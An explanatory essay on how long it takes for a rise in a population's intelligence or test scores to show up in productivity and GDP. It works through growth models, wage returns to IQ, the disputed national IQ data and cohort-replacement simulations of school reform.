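# The delay between a rise in a population's intelligence and a rise in its productivity

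## The question and the quantities involved

A country whose people become more intelligent should eventually produce more, but it is much less clear how long that takes. The length of the delay affects what governments can expect from better schools, nutrition and public health. It also affects how soon transformative AI (AI able to change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did) would raise output.

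Suppose that every worker in a country suddenly became much better at reasoning. Accountants find errors sooner, mechanics diagnose faults at the first attempt, and managers spot bad plans before they sign them. The machines, job descriptions, laws and working hours are the same as the day before. A statistician measures the country's output per hour after one year, ten years and forty years. Economists have arguments for two outcomes. Most of the gain might appear in the first measurement, or that measurement might look like any other year's and the gain might arrive a generation later.

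### Productivity and human capital

Two measures of productivity matter for the statistician's task. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, the part of output that measured inputs do not explain. A road crew that swaps its shovels for an excavator raises its labour productivity, although nobody has become more skilled. In TFP, the excavator counts as an input. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, wrote on AI and productivity for the Economic Innovation Group in August 2026. He calls TFP the more direct measure of what an economy can produce, but uses labour productivity for most purposes because it is simple and familiar.

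Human capital means the skills, knowledge and abilities that make workers productive. *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (Lucas, 1988) defines it so that a worker with twice the human capital of another is as productive as two workers like the other. Cognitive skills are narrower. They are the skills measured by tests of reasoning, mathematics, science or reading. A welder's steady hand, for example, is human capital that these tests don't measure.

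Where the overnight change would appear in the accounts depends partly on how labour is measured. If labour is measured only in hours, the same hours would produce more output, and the difference would be recorded as TFP. Adjusting hours for workers' skill would record the change as more labour input instead, but only if the adjustment picks it up. An adjustment based on years of schooling, a common measure of skill, would miss it because schooling would not have changed. *IQ in the Ramsey Model* (Jones, 2005) takes the simpler approach of treating a country's average IQ as a component of its TFP.

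A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts this kind of technology with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. Intelligence resembles a general-purpose technology in that it is useful in nearly every kind of work, so the history of electrification can be relevant to the delay between a rise in intelligence and a rise in productivity. One difference is that nobody has to buy or install a more intelligent workforce.

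### What IQ and PISA scores measure

IQ tests set problems in reasoning, vocabulary, memory and pattern completion, and compare each person's result with those of people of the same age. By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15 points, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test, so if everyone in a country became more able, the country would still average about 100 on the newest version. Researchers can see the rise only by giving an old version to a more recent group of people.

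The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs it every three or four years. It is meant to test how well students use knowledge more than how well they recall it. The OECD's *What is PISA*, for example, defines mathematics proficiency as the capacity to reason mathematically and to apply mathematics to real-world problems.

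The OECD's *PISA 2022 Results (Volume I)* explains how the scale works. The first time each subject was the main focus of a test (reading in 2000, mathematics in 2003, science in 2006), the OECD set the average across its member countries at 500 points and the standard deviation at 100. Later tests reuse some of the earlier questions, so scores are comparable over time and the average can change. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* gives averages of 482 in science, 463 in mathematics and 461 in reading, the lowest so far in all three.

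One standard deviation is 15 points of IQ or 100 points of PISA, and a rise of that size across a whole population would be very large. The typical person would perform at a level that only about one person in six had reached before. It would raise the average OECD pupil's science score from 482 to 582, above Singapore's 560 and not far below the 597 of the four Chinese provinces and cities that topped the 2025 ranking. The OECD estimates that pupils around age 15 gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, so 100 points would equal about five school years. However, the OECD warns against applying that rate mechanically to differences between countries.

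IQ and PISA scores overlap heavily, but 15 IQ points and 100 PISA points are not interchangeable, because the two scales are based on different tests and different groups of people. In *How Much Do Students' Scores in PISA Reflect General Intelligence*, Pokropek, Marks and Borgonovi (2021) analysed the answers of 3,472 Polish students who sat PISA in 2009 and again, with different questions, in 2010. The students also took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test that asks for the missing piece of a visual pattern and needs almost no schooled knowledge. A statistical model that separated one general ability from specific abilities in each subject fitted the answers better than the model PISA normally uses. PISA scores mostly reflected the general ability, and the subject-specific parts of the scores were too unreliable to interpret.

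That result comes from one country, and Pokropek and colleagues note that it may be due to PISA's deliberate breadth. It is still good reason to treat PISA scores as evidence about something close to intelligence. But a country's scores can also rise because its schools taught the tested material better, which need not make anyone quicker at solving unfamiliar problems.

### Level effects and growth effects

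Much of the dispute about delay depends on the distinction between level effects and growth effects, which Lucas called fundamental to thinking about policy and found muddled even in sophisticated discussions. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly rate of growth. The two can look the same for years. Lucas gave the example of removing an inefficiency that had reduced a country's output by 5 per cent. If output takes ten years to recover, yearly growth is about half a percentage point higher during that decade and then returns to its old rate.

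The table below extends that example. Output per hour starts at 100 and grows by 1.5 per cent a year, which Syverson gives as the American rate in the 2010s. In one case growth rises to 2 per cent for ten years and then returns to 1.5 per cent, and in the other it stays at 2 per cent.

| Output per hour after | No change in ability | Level effect | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 101.5 | 102.0 | 102.0 |
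| 10 years | 116.1 | 121.9 | 121.9 |
| 40 years | 181.4 | 190.5 | 220.8 |

For the first ten years, nobody could use the productivity figures to tell the two cases apart. By year forty, the level effect has left the country 5 per cent richer than it would have been, and the growth effect has left it 22 per cent richer. "Delay" also means something different in each case. Because a level effect has an end point, its delay can be measured as the number of years until half the gain has arrived. A growth effect has no end point, so the sensible measure is the time until the growth rate starts to change.

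Whether a rise in intelligence would raise the level of output or its growth rate depends on what the extra intelligence does. Hanushek and Woessmann (2020), in *Education knowledge capital and economic growth*, list three routes by which growth theory connects education to output. Education makes the workforce more productive, which moves the economy towards a higher level of output, after which the extra growth ends. It also increases the capacity to invent new products and processes, and it helps people to understand and adopt what others have invented. Invention leads most naturally to a growth effect, because a larger flow of new ideas can go on adding to output every year.

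Lucas showed how much can hang on a single assumption here. In his model a person's skill *h* grows at a pace that depends on the skill already there and on the share of time, 1 − *u*, that the person gives to learning:

*dh/dt* = *h*^ζ · *G*(1 − *u*)

If the exponent ζ is below one, each further percentage gain in skill takes more effort than the last, so skill cannot drive growth forever, however hard people study. If ζ equals one, the same share of time always buys the same percentage gain, and growth can continue from learning alone. Even then, an overnight jump in *h* has only a level effect, but a lasting improvement in how fast people learn, a larger *G*, would raise the growth rate. More intelligent people would plausibly have both a higher *h* and a larger *G*, so an overnight rise in intelligence could produce a level effect first and a growth effect afterwards.

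### Four ways a population's ability can rise

Discussions of intelligence and growth often run together four events with very different timing.

In the overnight case, adults become more intelligent all at once, in the middle of their careers and in the jobs they already hold. The case is artificial, but it removes any wait for intelligence to rise, so any remaining delay must come from the economy.

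Intelligence usually rises first among children, because of better schools, more iodine in the diet or less lead in the air. A child who benefits at birth starts work about twenty years later, so a country's ten-year-olds can be much more able than earlier ones while its workforce is unchanged. When these children do start work, they join colleagues who grew up under the old conditions and will not retire for decades.

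A third possibility is that workers get a tool that helps them think, such as the spreadsheet for accountants or, more recently, AI assistants for programmers. The tool can reach adults of every age as quickly as employers buy it. But workers are no more able than before once they stop using it, and they have to learn which of its answers to trust.

Finally, machines may do the thinking without a human worker. The supply of thinking would then depend on the number of computers and the quality of the software instead of the number of people, which might shorten the delay a good deal. It would also change the meaning of the main statistic, labour productivity, which is output divided by hours of human work. Output per hour worked would rise when a machine took over a job, even if the machine did it no better than the person had.

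Evidence about one kind of rise in intelligence must be adjusted before it is applied to another. If a school reform takes forty years to show up in national output, part of that delay is the time children need to grow up, which doesn't apply to AI systems. Similarly, a trial in which an AI assistant speeds up office work within weeks provides little evidence about how soon a country gains from healthier infants.

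### Two positions on the delay

On the quick-gains view, able people produce more wherever they work. Jones starts from wage studies, which find that higher IQ causes higher pay. In competitive markets, employers pay more because the worker produces more. When workers produce more, additional equipment becomes worth buying, so the stock of capital grows and multiplies the original gain. The result is a level effect, meaning that productivity rises to a higher level but does not keep growing faster. Jones's estimates of how much of the gap between rich and poor countries this explains rest on disputed national IQ averages, but the argument does not depend on them.

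Lucas's definition of human capital is the simplest version of the same view. If a worker with twice the skill equals two workers, the economy can absorb more ability just as it absorbs more workers, and nobody has to redesign anything. Lucas also allowed that a higher average level of skill in the population can make everyone more productive, including people whose own skill has not changed. No individual wage reflects this benefit, so wage studies understate the gain to the extent that this happens.

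In the redesign view, employers and governments shaped today's jobs, equipment and institutions around the old level of ability. A claims clerk who reasons twice as well still types into the same form and waits for the same approval, so most of the gain has to wait until someone changes the form and drops the approval. Syverson makes this argument about AI, saying that companies first have to make complementary investments. These are the training, new equipment and redesign of work that a new ability or technology needs before it raises productivity. Kishtainy draws the same lesson from earlier general-purpose technologies, whose full benefits required a broad and slow reorganisation of the economy.

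Both of these authors write about technologies, and applying their arguments to a population's intelligence is an analogy that leaves out an important difference. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign a factory, abler managers and engineers can redesign their own work, and might do it faster than their predecessors would have.

The quick-gains view also has a gap, at the first step of Jones's argument. Wage studies compare people within one economy at one time. An abler worker may earn more because they got one of a limited number of jobs in which ability matters a lot. Such studies show that these jobs exist, but not that there are enough of them for everybody, and an overnight rise in intelligence would not immediately create more.

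The two views differ on when the gains would appear in productivity statistics. If gains come quickly, most of the direct effect is visible after one year, further investment has added to it by year ten, and by year forty the economy is growing at its old rate from a higher level. If gains depend on redesigning institutions, productivity looks ordinary after one year, part of the rise is visible by year ten, and most of it comes between years ten and forty. On either view, an effect on the growth rate would raise the later figures further. The delay may also differ by job. Better reasoning would probably help a surgeon or a software engineer without a new institution, while a claims clerk could plausibly need one first.

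Six separate processes could hold the gain back. Several can run at the same time, so their lengths do not simply add up.

- Abler workers justify more and better equipment, which firms need years to finance and build.
- When only the young become abler, new entrants take decades to replace the workers who retire.
- Firms have to reorganise jobs, procedures and lines of authority before they can use the new ability fully.
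- Inventions that abler people make raise national output only as other firms and other countries adopt them.
- Official statistics omit many assets without physical form, such as procedures and organisational know-how, so measured productivity can at first understate the real gain.
- Some tasks, such as waiting for a crop to ripen or for a patient to recover, take as long as ever and limit total output however well people do the rest.

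## What a sudden rise in ability would do on its own

Capital adjustment is the easiest of the six processes to quantify, because the standard model of economic growth, which Robert Solow published in 1956, contains little else. The model has no job descriptions, no generations of workers and no gradual spread of inventions, so if everyone in it became more able overnight, only investment would take time. Any delay longer than the model's must come from something it leaves out.

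### Ability in the textbook growth model

In the model, output depends on capital and labour:

*Y* = *K*^a · (*AhL*)^(1 − a)

*Y* is a country's yearly output. *K* is its capital, such as machines, buildings and vehicles. *L* is the number of hours people work, *h* is the effective ability of the average worker, and *A* is the state of technology. The product *AhL* is the amount of labour adjusted for how much people can do in an hour. Acemoglu (2024), in *Economic Growth Lectures 2-3*, uses the same equation but merges *h* and *L* into one quantity of human capital.

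The exponent *a* is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1 per cent. In competitive markets, it equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. That share is about one third, so economists usually set *a* at 1/3.

If *h* rises by 10 per cent overnight, *K* stays where it was, because capital takes time to build, and output rises by a factor of 1.10^(2/3), or about 6.6 per cent. People in the model save a fixed fraction of what they produce, so they now save more, and investment exceeds what the country needs to maintain its capital. The capital stock grows, by less each year, until it too is 10 per cent above its old path. Output is then also 10 per cent higher, so the whole change is a level effect.

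### How quickly investment catches up

Near its new path, the economy closes a roughly constant share of the remaining gap each year. The share is

(1 − *a*)(*n* + *g* + *d*)

where *n* is the growth rate of the workforce, *g* is the growth rate of technology and *d* is the fraction of capital that wears out in a year. With 1 per cent for *n*, 1.5 per cent for *g* and 5 per cent for *d*, the bracket comes to 7.5 per cent and the speed to 5 per cent a year. Half the gap then closes in about 14 years (0.69 divided by 0.05). Faster wear speeds things up, because a country that replaces its machines sooner also sooner has the stock that its new rate of investment can support. A larger *a* slows things down. Extra capital then adds more to output, which pays for yet more capital, and the process takes longer to die away.

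Even a small adjustment is slow, as the fourteen years show, because savers can add only a little to the capital stock each year. Suppose the capital stock is worth three years of output. Raising it by 10 per cent costs 30 per cent of a year's output, but savers who put aside 22.5 per cent of their income have only about 1.5 per cent of output extra to invest in the first year, and part of the new capital wears out. Foreign investors could supply the money much faster, but the formula describes an economy closed to the rest of the world.

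Economists disagree about how quickly capital catches up. In *Transitional dynamics. Barro-style growth regressions*, Groth (2014) gets a half-life of 13 years from ordinary values, but the empirical estimates that he considers reasonable run from under 8 years to about 35. War damage is a rough check, since bombing destroys capital but leaves most of the other ingredients in place. In *The Solow Model*, Whelan (2021) cites the strong post-war recoveries of Germany and Japan, and a study of Vietnam in which Edward Miguel and Gerard Roland found little lasting difference by 2002 between heavily bombed regions and others. That is consistent with capital catching up within about thirty years, though it doesn't show whether ten would have been enough.

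The slow estimates make more sense if capital includes acquired skills as well as machines and buildings. Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992) added these skills in *The Empirics of Economic Growth*, reasoning that people build them up by investing in education much as firms invest in equipment. They noted that the American minimum wage, roughly the pay of labour without such skills, had averaged 30 to 50 per cent of the average manufacturing wage, so at least half of what workers earn is a return on skill. They calculated a half-life of 35 years, compared with 17 without acquired skills, by giving physical capital and acquired skills a third of income each and setting the bracket at 6 per cent.

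The definition of capital also changes how much of the gain is immediate. The table shows the effect of a 10 per cent rise in ability under both definitions, with the bracket at 7.5 per cent. In the right-hand column, the rise in ability improves only the third of the economy that is neither equipment nor acquired skill.

| Time since the rise in ability | Gain in output, counting only physical capital | Gain in output, counting acquired skills as capital too |
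|---|---|---|
| At once | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 1 year | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| 10 years | 7.9% | 4.7% |
| 40 years | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| In the end | 10% | 10% |

If the delay is the time until half the gain has arrived, the standard model has no delay, because about two thirds of the gain comes on the first day. Counting acquired skills as capital makes the delay about twelve years. That is probably too long for an overnight rise in intelligence, since people would presumably also get more out of the skills they already had.

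Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott, whom Jones cites, widen the definition of capital again to include the know-how inside firms, and put capital's total share between 0.55 and 0.65. Building that know-how is much of what the redesign view means by reorganising work, so setting *a* at one third leaves out most of the delay that view is about. The model can show that machines and buildings alone are unlikely to hold back most of the gain for decades, but not whether reorganising work would.

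### What a point of IQ is worth

The model shows how much a rise in *h* would raise output, but not how much a rise in intelligence would raise *h*. Economists usually estimate that from wages. Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, surveyed the wage studies for his own growth model and settled on 1 per cent higher pay for each IQ point. The estimates he collected vary widely. Two American studies gave about 1.2 per cent, the average for six developing countries was about 0.8, and the average in a review of 65 American estimates was 0.5. Comparing only people with the same schooling can cut the estimate by up to half, but it can also hide part of the effect, because abler people tend to stay in school longer.

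At 1 per cent per IQ point, a standard deviation of 15 points is worth about 15 per cent in pay. If a worker who earns 15 per cent more has 15 per cent more *h*, output in the standard model rises by 10 per cent at once and by 15 per cent once capital has adjusted. Jones treats IQ as part of TFP, so it also multiplies what machines contribute. In his model, output rises by 15 per cent at once and by 23 per cent in the end. With *a* at three quarters, the highest value he considers, the final gain is 75 per cent.

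The lower figures seem better founded. Within one economy, employers pay the same price for each unit of effective labour, so a 15 per cent difference in pay corresponds to a 15 per cent difference in *h*. The pay comparison does not show that machines become more productive too.

Differences between countries are far larger than any of these numbers. *National IQ and National Productivity* (Jones, 2011) reports that 15 points of average IQ go with about 150 per cent higher productivity across countries, compared with about 15 per cent higher wages within a country. The cross-country result comes from Jones's work with the psychologist Joel Schneider. In their *Intelligence, Human Capital, and Economic Growth* (2006), the association held in 455 regressions with different control variables.

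Jones and Schneider (2010), in *IQ in the Production Function*, compared the wages that immigrants from different countries earn in the United States. Each extra point of average IQ in the home country was associated with 1 per cent higher pay, the same as in ordinary wage studies. They calculated that this individual effect explains about one sixth of the world's inequality in income, measured in logarithms. So migrants mostly leave behind whatever makes the income differences between countries so large. It could be the intelligence of the people around them at home, or their home country's laws, capital and history.

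### Why a country might gain more than its workers do

Jones argues that most of the difference comes from spillovers, the benefits to other people that Lucas also allowed for. He calls this the hive mind and proposes four ways it could work. He doesn't estimate how fast each would act, but we can get some idea from how they work.

The first is saving. People with higher IQ scores tend to be more patient, both in experiments with real money and in hypothetical choices. A more patient country saves more and builds up more capital. Jones cites a correlation of 0.64 between countries' average IQ and their ratio of capital to output. This could only work slowly. In the textbook model, raising the saving rate from 20 to 22 per cent adds nothing to output at first and eventually adds about 5 per cent, with half of that gain arriving in 14 years. Some of the extra saving would also go abroad. Jones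 finds that countries with higher average IQ hold more American government debt relative to GDP, and such holdings raise a country's income without raising its output per hour.

Cooperation could improve much sooner. Jones collected results from dozens of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities. In this game, each player gains from cheating in any single round, but both do better over many rounds if neither cheats. Students at universities with higher average scores on the SAT, a standard American admissions test, cooperated more, by 5 to 8 per cent for each 100 points, though these universities also differ from others in many ways besides intelligence. In later experiments by Jones and two colleagues, a pair's combined IQ mattered five times as much as either player's own. These games last about an hour, which suggests that colleagues might start to trust each other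 more within weeks. But Jones's larger claim is about courts, political parties and armies that keep their bargains, and people would need years to build a reputation for that.

The teamwork argument comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of production, one mistake ruins the product. Suppose a product needs twenty steps and workers get each step right 95 per cent of the time. About 36 per cent of the products will work. If workers improve to 97 per cent, about 54 per cent will work, so a 2 per cent improvement in each worker raises the output of working products by about half.

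Teams that already do this kind of work would benefit the same day. A country that had avoided such products because its workers made too many errors would first have to build the factories and find customers, which could take a decade or more. Jones also has to explain why employers pay so little extra for ability within a country. Econlib, an economics website, summarises his answer as a model with two sectors. In it, the best workers do the delicate work, and their productivity sets the country's average wage. Less skilled people work in a "foolproof" sector, where errors cost less and employers have less reason to pay for small differences in skill.

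The effect through politics would probably be slowest. The economists Bryan Caplan and Stephen Miller found that Americans who scored higher on a vocabulary test were more likely to hold pro-market opinions, and that the test predicted those opinions better than education did. If such policies do raise output, more intelligent voters could make a country richer. That would require an election, then new laws, then a response from firms, so even a modest effect could take ten years. The evidence is also thin outside rich countries. Jones cites research in which the link between skill and support for trade was weaker in the poorest countries and may even have been reversed.

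Because of these mechanisms, a larger gain would also take longer to arrive. If 15 points of IQ raise output only by as much as they raise workers' own earnings, the country gains about 15 per cent, most of it immediately. If the national figure of 150 per cent is a true effect of intelligence, the spillovers have to more than double output on top of the individual effect. Most of those spillovers involve savings, new industries or laws, so most of the gain would take much longer to arrive.

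### Doubts about the national figure

There are good reasons not to accept it at face value. Wealth may raise test scores, rather than the other way around. Rich countries have better-fed children, less lead in the air and more years of schooling, all of which raise IQ scores. Jones cites estimates that iodine deficiency can lower a child's IQ by 13.5 points and iron deficiency by 7.5.

His main reply is that people in East Asia scored at or above European and American levels well before their countries became rich. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, in which scores rise only after incomes do. It also counts against a short delay, because China's average score was above 100 while the country was still poor. High measured ability evidently did not produce high output by itself. If the scores are right, something else held output back for decades, and China's institutions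 are an obvious possible cause.

Institutions also complicate the cross-country comparison. A country with secure property, honest courts and open trade is likely to be richer, and also to have better schools and healthier children. If a regression leaves out some of these factors, their effect on income will be attributed to IQ. The same problem arises with schooling. Acemoglu shows that the regressions of Mankiw, Romer and Weil imply that the country with the highest school enrolment should be about 8.5 times richer than the one with the lowest, while wage studies imply only two or three times. He attributes the difference to reverse causality and omitted differences between countries, rather than to large spillovers. Estimated returns to IQ are likewise larger for nations than for individuals.

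The quality of the data is another problem. Nearly all this work uses averages compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn and his co-authors. The 2002 version covered 81 countries with 163 sets of test results from across the twentieth century. Some sets came from fewer than 100 people or only from emigrants, and the figures for Peru and Colombia relied partly on scores from neighbouring countries. Jones acknowledges that some samples were whichever classrooms were available. In the lowest-scoring tenth of countries the median was 66, low enough that a psychologist in a rich country would consider diagnosing intellectual disability.

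Sear (2023) calls the dataset scientifically flawed and objects that people have used it to argue for a genetic hierarchy of races. She has asked journals to withdraw papers that rely on it. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* reports that she has listed 174 such papers, and that journals have attached formal warnings to readers, called expressions of concern, to three of Lynn's own. Warne (2022) describes a researcher whom a panel found guilty of scientific dishonesty over a paper that used the data. A court later overturned the verdict.

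Jones tried to show that the flaws don't matter for his purpose. He dropped the eight weakest countries in one test and raised every score below 90 to 90 in another, and his results barely changed. These checks can deal with a few bad numbers, but not with an error that affects poor countries generally. If children who have seldom held a pencil do badly on an unfamiliar test, their scores understate their ability, and the data will link low IQ to low income even where the difference in ability is small. International school tests have better samples, and studies that compare their scores with growth avoid Lynn's figures, but the same questions about institutions and reverse causation apply.

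The 150 per cent figure is therefore best read as a comparison between countries. It is poor evidence of what would happen in one country if its people became more intelligent, and the wage figure is a safer starting point for estimating that.

### If everyone gained at once

The wage figure could also be too high if able people are paid partly for being more able than others. A law firm that hires the ten best of a hundred applicants will still hire ten if all hundred improve. If the firm used ability only to rank applicants, and any of the hundred could already do the work, its output would not change, although the ten would still earn their high salaries.

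Several findings that Jones collected bear on how common this is. Workers' IQ scores correlate at 0.3 to 0.5 with managers' ratings of their job performance, and more strongly with objective measures of it. If high scores only helped people get hired, they would not predict how well people then did the job. In a study of men from Wisconsin, each extra IQ point measured at school was associated with about 0.7 per cent more pay at age 35 and 1.4 per cent more at 53. If employers had been paying for a first impression, this effect should have shrunk as they got to know the men. But promotion could produce the same pattern, since senior posts are limited and many people reach them in their fifties.

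The return is therefore unlikely to be entirely positional, though nobody can tell from wages alone how much of it is. If half of it were positional, a 15-point rise in IQ would raise effective ability by 7.5 per cent instead of 15, and output by about 5 per cent immediately and 7.5 per cent eventually. The positional share might also shrink over time. Employers with a hundred excellent applicants would have a reason to create more jobs that use their skills, much as firms had to find work for the skilled immigrants who arrived in Israel in the 1990s.

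## How long a more able generation takes to fill the workforce

When schools, food or public health improve, the workforce's ability rises only gradually, as more able school-leavers replace people who retire. This process is called cohort replacement. How long it takes depends mainly on how long people's careers last, so it is easier to calculate than most other parts of the delay.

### The arithmetic of replacement

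Hanushek and Woessmann use a simple simulation to project how school reform would affect GDP. It assumes that schools improve in equal steps over 15 years and that people work for 40 years, so one fortieth of workers retire each year and school-leavers replace them. The last workers who missed part of the reform retire 55 years after it began.

Suppose that every year group is the same size. People who start work in year *t* of the reform have *t*/15 of the full gain in skill, and they make up 1/40 of the workforce. Adding up everyone who has joined so far gives the fraction of the gain that the average worker has:

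- *t*²/1200 during the first 15 years
- (*t* − 7.5)/40 from year 15 to year 40
- 1 − (55 − *t*)²/1200 from year 40 to year 55

After 15 years, when the schools have finished improving, the average worker has only about 19 per cent of the gain. The figure then climbs by 2.5 percentage points a year and reaches 81 per cent after 40 years. After that it rises more slowly, because the workers then retiring went to partly reformed schools.

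Half the gain arrives after 27.5 years, which is half the length of the reform plus half the length of a career. Finishing the reform in five years instead of fifteen would bring the halfway point forward by only five years, and later retirement would delay it.

New entrants make up half the workforce sooner when the population is growing. This takes 15 years if the number of school-leavers has been growing by 2.5 per cent a year for decades, 20 years if the population is constant, and about 22 if numbers are shrinking by 1 per cent a year. The wait is therefore shorter in young countries, but still long. Collin and Weil (2020), in *The Effect of Increasing Human Capital Investment on Economic Growth and Poverty*, simulated higher investment in new cohorts with realistic populations. The gains were largest in poor countries and took considerable time to arrive.

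The simulation also measures the delay only from when the more able generation is about to leave school. A change that helps babies, such as iodised salt, takes about twenty years longer to reach the workforce. If every baby born after a certain date benefited, no workers would be more able for the first twenty years, half would be after forty, and all would be after sixty.

Damage to schooling spreads through the workforce in the same way. De la Maisonneuve, Égert and Turner, in *Quantifying the macroeconomic impact of COVID-19-related school closures*, estimate that productivity losses grow to 0.4 per cent after 45 years if schools closed for 12 weeks, and to 2.1 per cent if they closed for two years. By then, nearly everyone who was at school in 2020 will be of working age, and the oldest will be close to retirement.

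### From skills to GDP

Hanushek and Woessmann's projections use an estimate that one standard deviation of test scores adds 1.98 percentage points to yearly growth in GDP per head. A gain of 25 PISA points is a quarter of a standard deviation, so it would eventually add about half a percentage point. Until the new cohorts have replaced the old ones, growth rises only in proportion to the skill that has reached the workforce.

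During the first 15 years, the country gets the equivalent of less than one year at the full half-point of extra annual growth, and GDP ends up about 0.5 per cent higher than it would have been. After 40 years it has had the equivalent of 13.4 such years, and GDP is about 7 per cent higher. After 80 years it has had the equivalent of 52.5, and GDP is 30 per cent higher.

Official projections for the European Union give similar numbers. *TINA comes to European Education?* (Komatsu and Rappleye, 2020) reports that Hanushek and Woessmann told the European Commission that a 25-point improvement would be worth almost three times the EU's current GDP, or an average of 7 per cent of GDP for the rest of the century. The calculation above gives 3.2 times current GDP and the same 7 per cent, assuming underlying growth of 1.5 per cent and discounting future gains at 3 per cent a year. Less than a sixth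 of that discounted gain comes in the first 40 years.

Short summaries of this research can easily hide the delay. *Knowledge capital*, an outline of Woessmann's findings, puts the benefit of 25 PISA points at more than a quarter of income per head over fifty years. That is right for fifty years of growth at the full rate, but fifty years after the reform begins, the gain would be about 12 per cent.

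### The regression behind the projection

The figure of 1.98 comes from *Do better schools lead to more growth?* (Hanushek and Woessmann, 2012), which compared growth in GDP per head from 1960 to 2000 across 50 countries. Each country's test score was the average of all its available mathematics and science scores from international tests held between 1964 and 2003. Income and years of schooling in 1960 explained 25 per cent of the variation in growth between countries. Adding test scores raised that to 73 per cent, and years of schooling then had almost no relationship with growth. This could explain Lant Pritchett's earlier observation that many countries expanded their schools without growing faster.

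The estimate varies with the countries and control variables. Comparing countries only with others in the same region gives 1.7 points per standard deviation. Leaving out the ten East Asian countries gives 1.3, and controlling for open trade and secure property rights gives slightly less. Hanushek and Woessmann treat the estimates that control for institutions as a lower bound, because skilled people may be the reason a country has good institutions.

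Hanushek and Woessmann relate growth before 2000 to test scores that include some from 2003, although the pupils who sat the 2003 tests could not have contributed to that growth. They assume that countries' relative scores change little, so that recent pupils can stand in for older workers. Their finding that 73 per cent of the variation in scores was between countries gives the assumption some support.

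But this means the regression compares countries whose workforces have long differed, so it cannot show how quickly a country's growth responds when its scores rise. The 55 years come from the assumptions about reform and retirement, and nobody has measured them in GDP data.

### Tests of cause and effect

Countries with high scores may grow faster for other reasons. Hanushek and Woessmann checked this in four ways, each dealing with a different part of the problem.

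Growth may fund better schools and so raise scores. One test of this compared only scores from before 1985 with growth from 1980 to 2000. In the 25 countries with such early scores, the estimate rose to 3.8 points per standard deviation. Later growth can hardly have caused earlier scores, so simple reverse causation is unlikely. But the estimate is surprisingly large. Most workers over 30 in 1980 had left school before the earliest of these tests, and the pupils who took them were only part of the workforce in the following two decades. If those pupils' skills alone were responsible, the estimate should have fallen. The early scores probably reflect lasting differences between countries, in skills or in something else.

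As another check, Hanushek and Woessmann used only the part of each country's score that they could predict from features of its school system, such as external leaving exams, private schools, local control of teaching and teachers' relative pay. In one version they used the Catholic share of the population in 1900, because the Church's nineteenth-century opposition to state schools left some countries with more private schools today. The estimates ranged from 1.7 to 3.9. This makes it less likely that a general cultural respect for learning explains the result, but a government that runs schools well may also run other things well. Some of the estimates are also very imprecise. With leaving exams alone, the plausible range is −3.9 to almost 20.

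The most convincing evidence comes from immigrants in the United States. Among 258,977 immigrants who went to school in their home countries, earnings were about 16 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in the home country's average test score. The score made practically no difference for 50,597 immigrants from the same countries who went to school in America. A direct comparison of the two groups gives an effect of 14 per cent. Both groups work in the same economy, so foreign laws and institutions can't explain the gap. The skills people learn at school evidently make them more productive. But these results concern individual pay, and don't show whether better skills would raise a country's growth rate.

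Finally, Hanushek and Woessmann asked whether countries with improving scores also had improving growth. Trends in scores explained 38 per cent of the differences in growth trends between 1975 and 2000 in 15 OECD countries, and 64 per cent in the 12 countries with the longest records. Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of anything that stays constant, such as geography or old institutions.

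A yearly rise in scores of 1 per cent of a standard deviation went with a yearly rise in the growth rate of 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points. If workers' skills had risen as fast as pupils' scores, that would imply 7 to 12 percentage points of growth per standard deviation, several times the main estimate. If schools had improved only recently, workers' skills must have risen more slowly than pupils' scores, which makes the implied effect even larger. Hanushek and Woessmann say that rough calculations bring the two estimates close together, but the slow replacement of workers should widen the gap. With so few countries, the growth trends may well have had other causes.

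### The same reform as a level effect

The projection depends most on the assumption that a more skilled workforce permanently raises the rate of economic growth. Wages can be used to estimate the gain without that assumption. The American studies that Hanushek and Woessmann cite find that workers earn 10 to 19 per cent more for each standard deviation of test scores. At those rates, a gain of 25 PISA points would make the average worker 2.5 to 4.8 per cent more productive. If this is a one-time gain that doesn't raise later growth, GDP rises by the same percentage once the whole workforce has been replaced and capital has caught up.

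The table compares the two assumptions for the same reform. The level-effect columns assume that capital keeps pace with skill.

| Years since the reform began | Part of the skill gain in the workforce | GDP gain, growth effect | GDP gain, level effect, 10% return | GDP gain, level effect, 19% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 81% | 7% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 55 | 100% | 15% | 2.5% | 4.8% |
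| 80 | 100% | 30% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

After 15 years, the growth effect and the level effect are too small and too similar to tell apart, so a government that judged its reform then would learn very little about which assumption was right. After 80 years, the growth effect is six to twelve times as large as the level effect.

The time needed to build up capital would move the halfway point for output from 27.5 years to about 32. In the textbook growth model, machines and buildings take about 14 years to make half of their adjustment to a sudden rise in ability. The added delay is shorter here because ability rises gradually, so investment can follow it.

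In *How much do Educational Outcomes Matter in OECD Countries?* (2010), Hanushek and Woessmann consider the level-effect case and conclude that the choice between growth models matters less than academic discussions suggest. But under both models, they take the size of the effect from differences between countries. In one version of the 2012 regression, which uses the logarithm of initial income as the textbook model requires, the coefficients imply that an extra standard deviation of skill would eventually make a country nearly ten times richer. Half of that rise, measured in logarithms, would take more than 60 years. By comparison, an individual worker with the same advantage earns at most a fifth more.

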